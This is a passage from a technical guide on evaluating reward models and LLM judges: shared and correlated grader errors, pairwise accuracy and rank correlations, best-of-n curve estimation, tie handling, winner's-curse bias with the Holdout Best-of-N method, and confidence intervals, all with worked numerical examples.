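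They also evaluated the trained policies with two graders, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data and was prompted to compare two responses. PaLM 2 judged each pair eight times in each order, which was so expensive that the researchers used it only for policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 grader's, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the initial one. The researchers conclude that a grader trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate the policy's quality.

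### Judges from different companies

Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each one.

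They then used one model's answers to grade the others. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so this one overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern when judges compared pairs of responses. Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench 2 had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges each had 92% accuracy and this correlation, using one as the reference for the other would give a measured accuracy of about 93.5%, close to the true 92%, because the shared errors would nearly offset the effect of the reference's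 mistakes. With independent errors, the measured accuracy would be 85%.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If a label is wrong, three accurate judges will all disagree with it, and the analysis will count that as an error all three share. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. A few bad labels would affect the correlation far more for judges that are wrong on only 8%.

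Rubrics don't prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares prompted language models with cheaper, specialised decision models. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort settings. Possible causes include shared training data, disagreement among the human raters, and conventions that the raters followed but the rubric left out.

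Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If $J$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five open-weight models and two prompt styles, and measured a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. The three frontier judges are worth only 1.4. On the safety pairs, a majority vote of those three was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), too, the best single judge outperformed the panel.

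A weaker judge's errors may be more independent. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07 on RewardBench 2. But the open-weight judges averaged 66% accuracy, so using one as the only reference would make $c$ small but $e$ large.

### Two graders in a 2026 protocol

Zhao and Jun study active preference learning, in which an algorithm chooses the response pairs that people label, so that a reward model can learn from fewer labels. To test the reward models, they set aside 1,000 prompts and sampled 8 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at temperature 0.8. Each reward model selected one response per prompt. The reference scores came from two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B.

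The graders scored each of the 8,000 responses once, and the researchers reused those scores for every method, labelling budget and training run. They reported

$$\text{relative improvement} = 100\times\frac{\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r_{\text{base}}}{\bar r_{\text{base}}-\bar r_{\text{rand}}},$$

where the three terms are the average reference scores of responses selected by the new method's reward model, by a baseline's reward model, and at random. If these are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.0, the new method improves on the baseline's gain by 20%. Adding a constant to a prompt's scores changes all three averages equally and cancels out, as does multiplying all of a grader's scores by a positive constant. This lets the researchers compare results from graders with different scales. The drawback is that the percentage becomes very large when the baseline barely beats random selection. With a baseline average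 of 1.05 and a new average of 1.15, the same 0.1 lead would count as a 200% improvement.

The new method did better than all five baselines under both graders at all three labelling budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. Using a second grader makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of one model, because the two differ in size, developer and most of their training data.

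The two graders are still related. According to its model card, *INF Outcome Reward Model* was trained on a derivative of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, with added GPT-4o ratings of how much better each preferred response is. Liu and colleagues started from the same 80,000 pairs when they built the other grader's training data. Both graders also build on Llama 3.1. Both sets of scores could therefore reflect a stylistic preference that came from the shared pairs or from Llama.

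The overlap is smaller than it may sound, because the Skywork grader trained on 26 million pairs and annotators rechecked part of the starting collection. All the methods chose from the same pool of training pairs, so a bias shared by the graders doesn't automatically favour the new method. It would if the new method's choices taught its reward model more of the style that both graders like, and agreement between the graders can't rule that out.

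Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. A tester who picks two highly ranked open reward models without checking for this overlap is therefore quite likely to pick related ones.

The graders also differ in accuracy. Liu and colleagues, who developed the Skywork grader, report that it agrees with 77.3% of the human votes in PPE, while the larger INF grader agrees with 64.2%. If every disagreement were an independent grader error, a true gap of 10 points in pairwise accuracy would shrink to 5.5 points with the Skywork grader and 2.8 with the INF grader. The real loss is probably smaller because individual votes contain errors too, and Zhao and Jun report average scores instead of pairwise accuracy. Still, agreement from the INF grader adds less support than agreement from a second grader as accurate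 as Skywork would.

### Checking the reference

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts with 8 responses each and wants to use a judge model as the main reference. People can check a small part of the pool. The tester picks 200 prompts at random and takes two pairs from each. One pair is random, and the other contains the response that best-of-8 keeps and one of the remaining seven. Three raters compare each pair without seeing any scores, and the majority verdict counts. This takes 1,200 comparisons. Comparing every pair of responses to each of the 1,000 prompts would take 28,000, even with one rater.

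The tester should analyse the two kinds of pair separately, because a reference can be accurate on ordinary responses and poor on the ones the reward model selects. If the judge disagrees with the majority on 40 of the 200 random pairs, $e$ is about 20%, give or take 5.5 points. If the reward model is also wrong on 24 of those 40, shared errors are making it look more accurate than it is. The raters shouldn't consult the judge model or a closely related model, since that could bring the judge's errors into the check.

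The tester should then add a second reference of a different kind, such as a program that checks the mathematics and coding prompts. If the main reference is a reward model, a prompted judge that wasn't trained on the same preferences can grade a subset, as PaLM 2 did for Eisenstein and colleagues. The tester should compare the base model, preference data and source of labels for both references and the reward model under test. If a developer hasn't published these details, the tester can't assume that the errors are independent.

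The report should give the results under each reference separately, because averaging them would hide any disagreement. It should also break down the disagreements by prompt type, response length, format and $n$. If the judge's best-of-n curve keeps rising until $n=8$ while the program's levels off at $n=4$, raters should read the responses selected at $n=8$. They may find wrong answers that the judge overrated, or correct answers that the program rejected because of their format.

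## Computing accuracy, rank agreement and best-of-n curves

Once every response in a pool has a proxy score and a reference score, a tester can compare the two scores in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which reward model looks better. Suppose reward models A and B score the same five responses to one prompt, and the responses have reference scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The table lists these reference scores in the order that each reward model ranks the responses.

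| | Lowest proxy score | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each model misplaces one response. A puts the second-worst response at the top, and B puts the second-best at the bottom.

### Pairwise accuracy

To calculate pairwise accuracy, the tester first leaves out any pair with equal reference scores, since it has no right order. Of the $P$ pairs that remain for a prompt, let the proxy score order $P_+$ correctly and $P_-$ wrongly, and give equal scores in $P_0$. Counting a tie as half right,

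$$a = \frac{P_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0}{P}.$$

The half credit is a common convention. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it in *WebGPT*, which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. When one label called two answers equally good and another preferred one of them, the researchers counted this as 50% agreement.

Five responses make ten pairs. Reward model A wrongly ranks the response scored 0.3 above those scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Reward model B wrongly ranks the response scored 0.6 below those scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Each model orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 0.70.

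Every pair counts equally, so ranking a response scored 0.3 above one scored 0.9 lowers A by the same amount as ranking it above one scored 0.4. An error among the best responses also lowers A as much as an error among the worst.

The tester should calculate accuracy for each prompt and then average across prompts, because combining all the pairs gives some prompts more weight than others. If a prompt has 32 responses labeled right or wrong, 16 correct responses make 256 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, but 4 correct responses make only 112. Taking five pairs from every prompt, as Frick and colleagues did for PPE, also weights the prompts equally but leaves most of the pairs unused.

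An accuracy well below 0.5 is also informative. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline in PPE that favours long responses, picked the correct program in only 31% of the programming pairs, so the correct program in those pairs was usually the shorter one.

### Rank correlation within a prompt

Kendall's correlation, written $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If no reference scores tie,

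$$\tau = \frac{P_+ - P_-}{P} = 2a-1.$$

Kendall's correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and A and B both get 0.4. It is pairwise accuracy on another scale, so reporting both adds little. Statistical software often calculates a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties. When there are ties, tau-b no longer corresponds exactly to pairwise accuracy.

Spearman's correlation compares positions instead of pairs. Let $d_i$ be the difference between a response's position by proxy score and its position by reference score. Without ties,

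$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

Model A ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the reference scores rank them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2. The squared differences add up to 12 for both A and B, so each model has $\rho = 1-72/120 = 0.4$. Because the differences are squared, moving one response three places lowers $\rho$ as much as moving nine responses one place each. But a large move at the bottom of the ranking lowers $\rho$ as much as an equally large one at the top.

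Rank correlations don't depend on how far apart the reference scores are. Pearson's correlation does, because it uses the scores themselves, but it measures how closely the reward model's scores and the reference scores follow a straight line. A reward model can order every response correctly and still have a Pearson correlation below 1 because its scores bunch together at one end.

PPE's human-vote results include Spearman and Kendall correlations, but Frick and colleagues calculated them between two rankings of 20 language models, one from the reward model's preferences and one from people's votes. Athene-RM-70B has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on this test but agrees with only 67% of individual votes, because each language model's place depends on many votes and errors on single pairs largely average out. A correlation of 0.93 across the responses to one prompt would be a much stronger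 result.

### Why pooled correlations mislead

A single correlation calculated over the responses from all prompts together can be misleading, because each prompt's proxy scores have an arbitrary offset. Here are two more hypothetical reward models, tested on one easy prompt and one hard prompt with three responses each.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Correlation within each prompt | Pooled correlation |
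|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | | |
| Model C | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| Model D | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 1 | −0.94 |

Model C gets every pair wrong, and best-of-3 would keep the worst response to each prompt. But its pooled Pearson correlation is 0.94, because it gives higher scores on the prompt with better responses. Model D gets every pair right but has a very poor pooled correlation.

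A real reward model is unlikely to be this extreme, but the same effect can still make its pooled correlation misleadingly high or low. Prompts differ greatly in difficulty, and a reward model that has learned only which prompts are easy will show a positive pooled correlation. That knowledge doesn't help with best-of-n selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

Calculating the correlation within each prompt and averaging the results removes the effect of differences in average score between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores before pooling also does this, but it gives more influence to prompts with widely spread scores. A correlation is undefined when every response to a prompt has the same reference score, so the tester should report how many prompts were excluded for this reason.

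### The top of the ranking

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response with the highest proxy score also has the highest reference score. B gets this prompt right and A gets it wrong. RewardBench 2 uses this measure for most of its rows.

Top-1 accuracies from pools of different sizes aren't comparable, because random guessing succeeds with probability $1/M$ when a pool of $M$ responses has a single best one. Top-1 accuracy also gives no partial credit. If the best response scores 0.90, choosing one that scores 0.89 counts as a failure, and so does choosing one that scores 0.10.

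*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tests a range of measures on five responses per prompt, including two from search engine research that fall between top-1 accuracy and the correlations. Mean reciprocal rank, in its usual form, takes one divided by the best response's position from the top of the reward model's ranking. A ranks the best response second and gets 0.5, while B ranks it first and gets 1.

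The other, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), uses the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. In a common version, the tester divides the reference score of the response in position $j$ from the top by $\log_2(j+1)$, adds up the results, and divides this sum by the same sum for a perfect ranking. A gets 0.84 and B gets 0.96. Most of the measures that Wen and colleagues tried were about equally good at predicting how well policies turn out.

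### Right-or-wrong labels

When a program labels each response right or wrong, testers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, the tester picks a threshold and treats every response with a higher proxy score as correct. The tester then moves the threshold from high to low, plotting the share of correct responses above it against the share of incorrect responses above it.

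The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher proxy score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Within a single prompt, this is the same as pairwise accuracy, so it has the same weakness.

If a reference score above 0.5 counts as right, two of the five responses are right and three are wrong. That gives six pairs of one right and one wrong response. A orders four of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.67. B orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But best-of-5 selects a wrong response with A and a right one with B.

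For PPE, Frick and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores in each row so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, then calculated the ROC curve from the rescaled scores. This removes the offsets between prompts without changing the order within any row. But the combined curve still depends on comparisons between responses to different prompts, so it can penalise a reward model that ranks the responses to every prompt correctly.

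In an example with two prompts and three responses each, the first prompt's correct responses have rescaled scores of 1 and 0.5, and its incorrect response has 0. The second prompt's correct response has 1, and its incorrect responses have 0.8 and 0. Every correct response scores higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt, but the incorrect 0.8 on the second prompt is higher than the correct 0.5 on the first. The combined AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, while the average of the two separate AUCs is 1.

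### The best-of-n curve

The best-of-n curve measures selection directly. If $s$ is the proxy score and $g$ the reference score, its height at $n$ is

$$R(n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[g\big(x,\ \text{the response with the highest } s \text{ among } y_1,\dots,y_n\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over prompts $x$ and over sets of $n$ responses sampled from the policy. At $n=1$ there is nothing to choose between, so the curve starts at the policy's average reference score.

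A tester can estimate $R(n)$ from a single pool of $M$ responses per prompt by averaging the reference score of the response that best-of-$n$ keeps over every possible subset of $n$ responses. Nakano and colleagues describe this method and used it to predict how people would rate WebGPT's best-of-n answers. It needs far fewer responses than running best-of-$n$ repeatedly. Estimating $R(16)$ from a hundred separate runs takes 1,600 responses per prompt, and the tester then has to start again for the next value of $n$.

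A pool of 32 has about 601 million subsets of 16, but nobody has to list them. Sort the responses by proxy score from lowest to highest, and call the reference score of the $i$-th response $g_i$. The $i$-th response wins a subset when the subset contains it and nothing above it. The other $n-1$ members must then come from the $i-1$ responses below, which allows $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ choices. There are $\binom{M}{n}$ subsets in all, so the average reference score of the winners is

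$$\hat R(n)=\sum_{i=n}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\,g_i.$$

The sum starts at $i=n$ because a response with fewer than $n-1$ others below it can't win. With $M=5$, the weights are as follows.

| | Lowest proxy score | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| n = 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
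| n = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| n = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For model A at $n=3$, the estimate is $0.1\times0.6+0.3\times0.9+0.6\times0.3=0.51$. The tester does the same for every prompt and averages the results.

If the responses are independent samples from the policy, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many pools. Any subset of $n$ responses is then a fair sample, so the expected reference score of its winner is $R(n)$. Averaging over subsets leaves this expected value unchanged even though the subsets overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent.

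Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a pool with a fixed mixture of policies doesn't quite meet this condition. If four of eight responses come from one policy and four from another, a random pair contains one of each 57% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent draws from an even mixture.

### Same accuracy, different curves

Sorting the responses by reference score instead of proxy score gives the ceiling, the best curve any reward model can achieve on the same pool.

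| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

A and B have the same pairwise accuracy, Kendall correlation and Spearman correlation. But B's best-of-n curve rises to the ceiling, while A's peaks at $n=2$ and is below random choice from $n=4$ onward.

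The two curves have the same value at $n=2$ because best-of-2 depends only on pairs. Each misordered pair lowers the total over all pairs by the difference between its two reference scores. These differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A's three errors, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for B's. Both sets add up to 1.0, or 0.10 per pair over ten pairs, which is exactly how far both curves are below the ceiling at $n=2$. The value at $n=2$ is therefore closely related to pairwise accuracy, but it also takes the size of each error into account.

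At larger $n$, where the errors fall in the ranking matters as well as how many there are. The response with the highest proxy score wins every subset that contains it, which is a share $n/M$ of all subsets. A ranks a poor response first, so that response wins 40% of the time at $n=2$, 80% at $n=4$ and always at $n=5$. B scores a good response too low. This lowers the best-of-$n$ result only when the subset contains nothing better, which becomes less likely as $n$ grows.

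Real reward models with similar accuracy can differ in this way too. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the others. The best-of-n curves of the others hardly fell with one gold model, but nearly all fell noticeably with another, even though the accuracies were similar. A small invented example can't account for this difference.

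The ceiling puts the height of a curve in context. With right-or-wrong labels and $c$ correct responses in the pool, it is the chance that a subset contains at least one of them:

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-c}{n}}{\binom{M}{n}}.$$

Programming benchmarks report this quantity as pass@k, with $k$ in place of $n$. If 4 of 32 responses are correct, the ceiling at $n=8$ is 70%, while random choice succeeds 12.5% of the time. A reward model that reaches 40% on such a prompt does far better than random choice but still often picks a wrong response when a correct one is available.

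Dividing the gain over random choice by the largest possible gain gives a figure that is easier to compare between pools:

$$\frac{R(n)-R(1)}{R_{\text{ceiling}}(n)-R(1)}.$$

Wen and colleagues call this the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value means a smaller loss. At $n=2$, A and B both achieve 47% of the possible gain. At $n=5$, B rises to 100% and A falls to −36%.

### Ties, large pools and large n

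When two responses have equal proxy scores, sorting software usually keeps them in the order in which they appear in the file. If the file lists correct responses last, an ascending sort will rank them above the incorrect responses they tie with, and the best-of-n curve will be too high.

The fix is to give each tied response the average of the weights for the positions that the tied group occupies. Shah and Li show that this is equivalent to choosing among tied winners at random. For example, if A gave its top two responses the same score, their reference scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would each have a weight of 0.5 at $n=5$, and the estimate would be 0.60. Without averaging, the software would output either 0.90 or 0.30. Ties are common when the proxy score comes from a judge that gives whole-number ratings. If a reward model gives every response the same score, averaging correctly produces a flat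 curve.

Large pools cause a numerical problem, since the binomial coefficients become enormous. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used the estimator on 1,000 prompts with 12,500 responses each, and some of the coefficients for a pool of that size have thousands of digits. Shah and Li avoid calculating them. The top response always has a weight of $w_M=n/M$, and the other weights follow from

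$$w_{i-1}=w_i\,\frac{i-n}{i-1}.$$

With $M=5$ and $n=3$, this gives 0.6, then $0.6\times2/4=0.3$, then $0.3\times1/3=0.1$, as in the table of weights.

Estimates near $n=M$ are noisy whichever formula is used. At $n=M$ there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt is the reference score of a single response. At $n=M-1$ the $M$ subsets are nearly identical, and the same response ranks first in all but one of them. The estimate is still unbiased, but it depends heavily on which response ranked first.

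To see how quickly the information decreases as n grows, the tester can divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights. This gives the number of equally weighted responses that would produce about the same noise, assuming the reference scores vary independently and by similar amounts.

| Pool of 32 | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of responses | 32 | about 7 | about 3 | 1 |
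| Separate batches of n in the pool | 32 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row shows what a tester would get by splitting the pool into separate batches and recording one winner from each. Averaging over subsets is better than this in the middle of the range, but has no advantage at $n=32$. A tester who cares most about best-of-16 would do well to sample 64 responses per prompt, if the budget allows, or to use many more prompts.

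### Reducing a curve to one number

Frick and colleagues give three ways to summarise a best-of-n curve, which they apply to PPE's pools of 32.

The first is the highest point the curve reaches at any $n$, which is 0.55 for A and 0.90 for B. It doesn't reflect later falls, such as A's drop from 0.55 to 0.30. A developer can achieve it only by knowing which $n$ to stop at, and that takes reference scores. The highest of 32 noisy estimates also tends to be too high.

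The second is the end point, the value at $n=M$, which is 0.30 for A and 0.90 for B. Subtracting it from the highest point shows how far the curve has fallen, 0.25 for A and 0 for B. But the end point is the noisiest estimate on the curve, and it changes with the size of the pool. With a pool of two, A and B would have had the same end point on average.

The third is the squared error from the ceiling. For each subset, the tester takes the difference between the reference score of the selected response and that of the best response available, and squares it. The summary is the average over all subsets of a given size, and then over all sizes:

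$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g_{\text{selected}}-g_{\text{best}}\big)^2\Big].$$

PPE's labels are 0 or 1, so the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong response even though a right one was available, and 0 otherwise. The average for each $n$ is therefore the gap between the ceiling and the curve. With graded reference scores, squaring gives large mistakes more weight, and A's error is 0.153 compared with 0.013 for B.

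This summary gives every $n$ from 1 to $M$ the same weight, but developers rarely care about all of them equally. A developer who has already settled on best-of-8 should look at the curve at $n=8$, because two reward models with the same summary may differ there.

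## Noise, reused scores and confidence intervals

The proxy score of the response that best-of-n keeps is too high on average. This happens for two reasons, which need different remedies.

A fixed reward model gives a response the same score every time, so scoring it again won't reveal an error. If the model overrates long answers, best-of-n will tend to keep them, and the model will overrate them just as much if the tester also uses it to grade the winners. The tester needs a reference score from a source that doesn't share this error.

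A judge model may also overrate long answers, and its scores vary from call to call. When several responses are about equally good, the one with the highest score often got it by luck. The tester can correct for this luck by having the same judge score that response again, because the new score is as likely to be unlucky as lucky.

### How much scores vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Their order also changed between calls, so a preference for whichever response came first may explain some of the variation.

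Other judges are more consistent. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that have lists as answers, GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer five times and gave the same score every time for 86–90% of them. The average score over 9,045 answers changed by at most 0.0017. But random errors nearly cancel out over thousands of answers, so a stable average doesn't guarantee stable selection. Best-of-n compares a handful of single scores and favours the ones with the largest upward errors.

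Scores from a reward model that should be deterministic can still vary slightly. In *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects article by the RewardBench software's developers, a strong reward model's accuracy on 985 pairs rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the batch size (the number of texts processed together) increased from 1 to 20. With a faulty implementation of another model, scores for five copies of the same text ranged from −2.74 to −1.98. Testers should use the same software, numerical precision and batch size for every reward model they compare.

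### Selecting for luck

Suppose two responses both have a true score of 0, and a judge scores each one once with independent standard normal noise. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is 0 in expectation. The gap is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so its expected value is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13. The winner's score is therefore 0.56 too high on average.

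The effect grows with $n$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum of 4 standard normal scores as 1.03 and of 16 as 1.77. A best-of-n curve plotted from these scores would rise steadily even though selection doesn't pick better responses.

When the responses really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let the true scores for a prompt be normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, let the noise have standard deviation $e$, and write $\kappa_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. Hu and Tang's model then gives

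$$\text{true gain}=\kappa_n\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},\qquad \text{overstatement}=\kappa_n\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With $s=e=1$ and $n=16$, the winner's score is 2.50 above the prompt's average, but its true score is only 1.25 above. With half the noise ($e=0.5$), these gaps are 1.97 and 1.58.

This bias raises the best-of-n curve when the same judge selects and grades the responses. When a reward model selects them and a separate judge grades them, the judge's random errors don't affect which responses are selected, so they make the curve noisier without raising it.

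Noisy reference scores also make the ceiling too high, because the tester sorts the responses by reference score and then averages those same scores. The reward model then seems to achieve a smaller share of the possible gain than it really does.

Using one set of reference scores to sort the responses and another to grade them makes the estimated ceiling too low on average, because the sorting sometimes puts the wrong response first. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) explains that no estimator of the largest true average is unbiased in general. A tester with several reference scores per response can report this low estimate and the high one from reusing the same scores as a rough range for the ceiling.

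### Holdout Best-of-N, step by step

Shah and Li have the judge score each response $K$ times, and use some of the scores to select and others to evaluate, so that no score is used for both at once. They then rotate the roles until every score has been used for both. Here is an invented example with three responses and $K=3$.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
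| Response B | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Response C | 3 | 5 | 4 |

1. Scores 1 and 2 select. Their averages are 7 for A, 6.5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins. Its score 3 is 4.
2. Scores 2 and 3 select. The averages are 4.5, 7.5 and 4.5, so B wins. Its score 1 is 6.
3. Scores 3 and 1 select. The averages are 6.5, 7 and 3.5, so B wins again. Its score 2 is 7.

The Holdout estimate is the average of 4, 6 and 7, which is 5.67. The scores used to select these winners averaged 7.17. When the pool has more than $n$ responses, the tester applies the subset-counting weights in each round instead of picking a single winner.

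In each round, the evaluation score didn't affect the choice of winner, so its expected value is the winner's true average score from this judge. The three rounds share scores, so they aren't independent, but averaging them doesn't introduce bias.

The estimate applies to a selector that uses two scores per response, because each round selected on two. It doesn't measure how well selection on all three would do, which could be better or worse. Shah and Li give an example in which using more scores does worse. Two responses have true averages of 0 and 0.5, and noise adds or subtracts 1 from each score with equal probability. Selecting on one score gives an expected result of 0.375, while selecting on the average of two gives 0.344.

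### Why one score has to be left over

Suppose a selector uses $J$ scores per response and the tester has a table with $K$ scores per response. Shah and Li prove that the table allows an unbiased estimate of the selector's result only if $J<K$. Unbiased here means right on average for any score distributions, as long as the scores are independent and each response's distribution stays the same between calls.

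The simplest case shows why. The judge gives two responses scores of 0 or 1. The first gets a 1 with probability $p$, and the second always gets a 0. A selector with $J=1$ picks the first response if it scores 1, and chooses at random if both score 0. The expected true score of its choice is

$$p\times p+(1-p)\times\frac{p}{2}=\frac{p}{2}+\frac{p^2}{2}.$$

With $K=1$, the tester sees a single 0 or 1 for the first response. If the tester's estimate is $u$ after a 0 and $v$ after a 1, its average is $u(1-p)+vp$. This is a straight line in $p$, but the target is a curve, so no choice of $u$ and $v$ makes them equal for every $p$. With a second score, the average can include a $p^2$ term, because both scores are 1 with probability $p^2$.

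For larger $J$, the probability that the first response wins includes powers of $p$ up to $p^J$, and multiplying by the winner's true score raises the highest power to $p^{J+1}$. The average of any estimate from $K$ scores contains no power of $p$ above $p^K$, so the tester needs $K$ to be at least $J+1$. Knowing that the noise is normal, and how large it is, doesn't help. Shah and Li show that with two responses, the same limit applies even then.

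### What it costs

Removing the bias makes the estimate more variable. Shah and Li measure the effect by mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. With normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $J=K-1$, the worst-case error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2/\sqrt{K}$. If the tester accepts some bias, the worst-case error can shrink in proportion to $\sigma^2/K$. Collecting four times as many scores then cuts it to a quarter, rather than to a half as with the unbiased method.

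For two equally good responses with $K=16$, Holdout has a mean squared error of $0.118\sigma^2$. Reporting the higher of the two average scores gives a result that is $0.14\sigma$ too high on average, but its mean squared error is only $0.063\sigma^2$, so it is the better method for a single prompt. Over 500 such prompts, the random errors mostly cancel, and Holdout's typical error falls to $0.015\sigma$ while the biased method is still $0.14\sigma$ too high. Most tests average over hundreds of prompts, so removing the bias usually matters more than reducing random error. It matters less when one response in the pool is clearly best, because noise then rarely changes which response scores highest and there is little bias to remove.

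Holdout is also much more precise when the selector uses few scores. In one simulation, a selector used one score for each of eight responses, with true averages between 0.2 and 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 0.6.

| Typical error on one pool | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating which score selects | 0.240 | 0.138 |
| Selecting on score 1, evaluating on the rest | 0.379 | 0.271 |
| Reusing the winning score | 0.845 | 0.831 |

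More scores barely improve the estimate that reuses the winning score, because almost all of its error is bias. Rotation gives the smallest error on each pool, but it needs 32 judge calls at $K=4$. Selecting on score 1 needs only 11, because the tester rescores only the winner. For the same total number of calls, selecting on score 1 had about 18% less variance than rotation over many prompts. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to generate the responses, and including it could reverse the result.

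To evaluate selection on all $K$ scores, a tester can have the judge score the winner once more. With eight responses and three selection scores each, this takes 25 calls, compared with 32 for a full table of four scores each. The new score is unbiased for any number of selection scores. This method requires access to the same version of the judge, so it won't work with old scores from a judge that no longer exists.

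### What repeated scores can't fix

Shah and Li tested their method only on synthetic scores, where they knew the true averages and the noise met their assumptions. Real calls may not be independent. For example, a judge may misread the same sentence in a response on most calls. In a simulation with $K=8$ and true averages between 0 and 1, the estimate was 0.04 too high when 10% of the noise variance was common to all of a response's scores, and 0.14 too high when 40% was. A deterministic reward model is the extreme case, since its held-out scores are identical to the scores that selected the winner.

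Even with independent scores, the method estimates the judge's average score for the selected response, which may differ from what people would prefer. Repeated scoring reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judge models scored student essays at least three times each. Averaging two calls was enough to make the scores highly repeatable, but the judges still predicted a trained human's scores less well than a second human did on three of the four English essay sets.

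### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if the tester drew another set of prompts from the same source. The tester should first reduce each prompt to one number, such as the height of its best-of-n curve at $n=8$ or its pairwise accuracy. For $Q$ prompts, let $\bar h$ be the average of these numbers and $d$ their standard deviation. The usual 95% interval is

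$$\bar h \pm 1.96\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{Q}}.$$

With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.45 across prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.039. The standard deviation already reflects differences between prompts, random variation in the policy's responses, and judge noise, so the tester doesn't have to estimate these separately.

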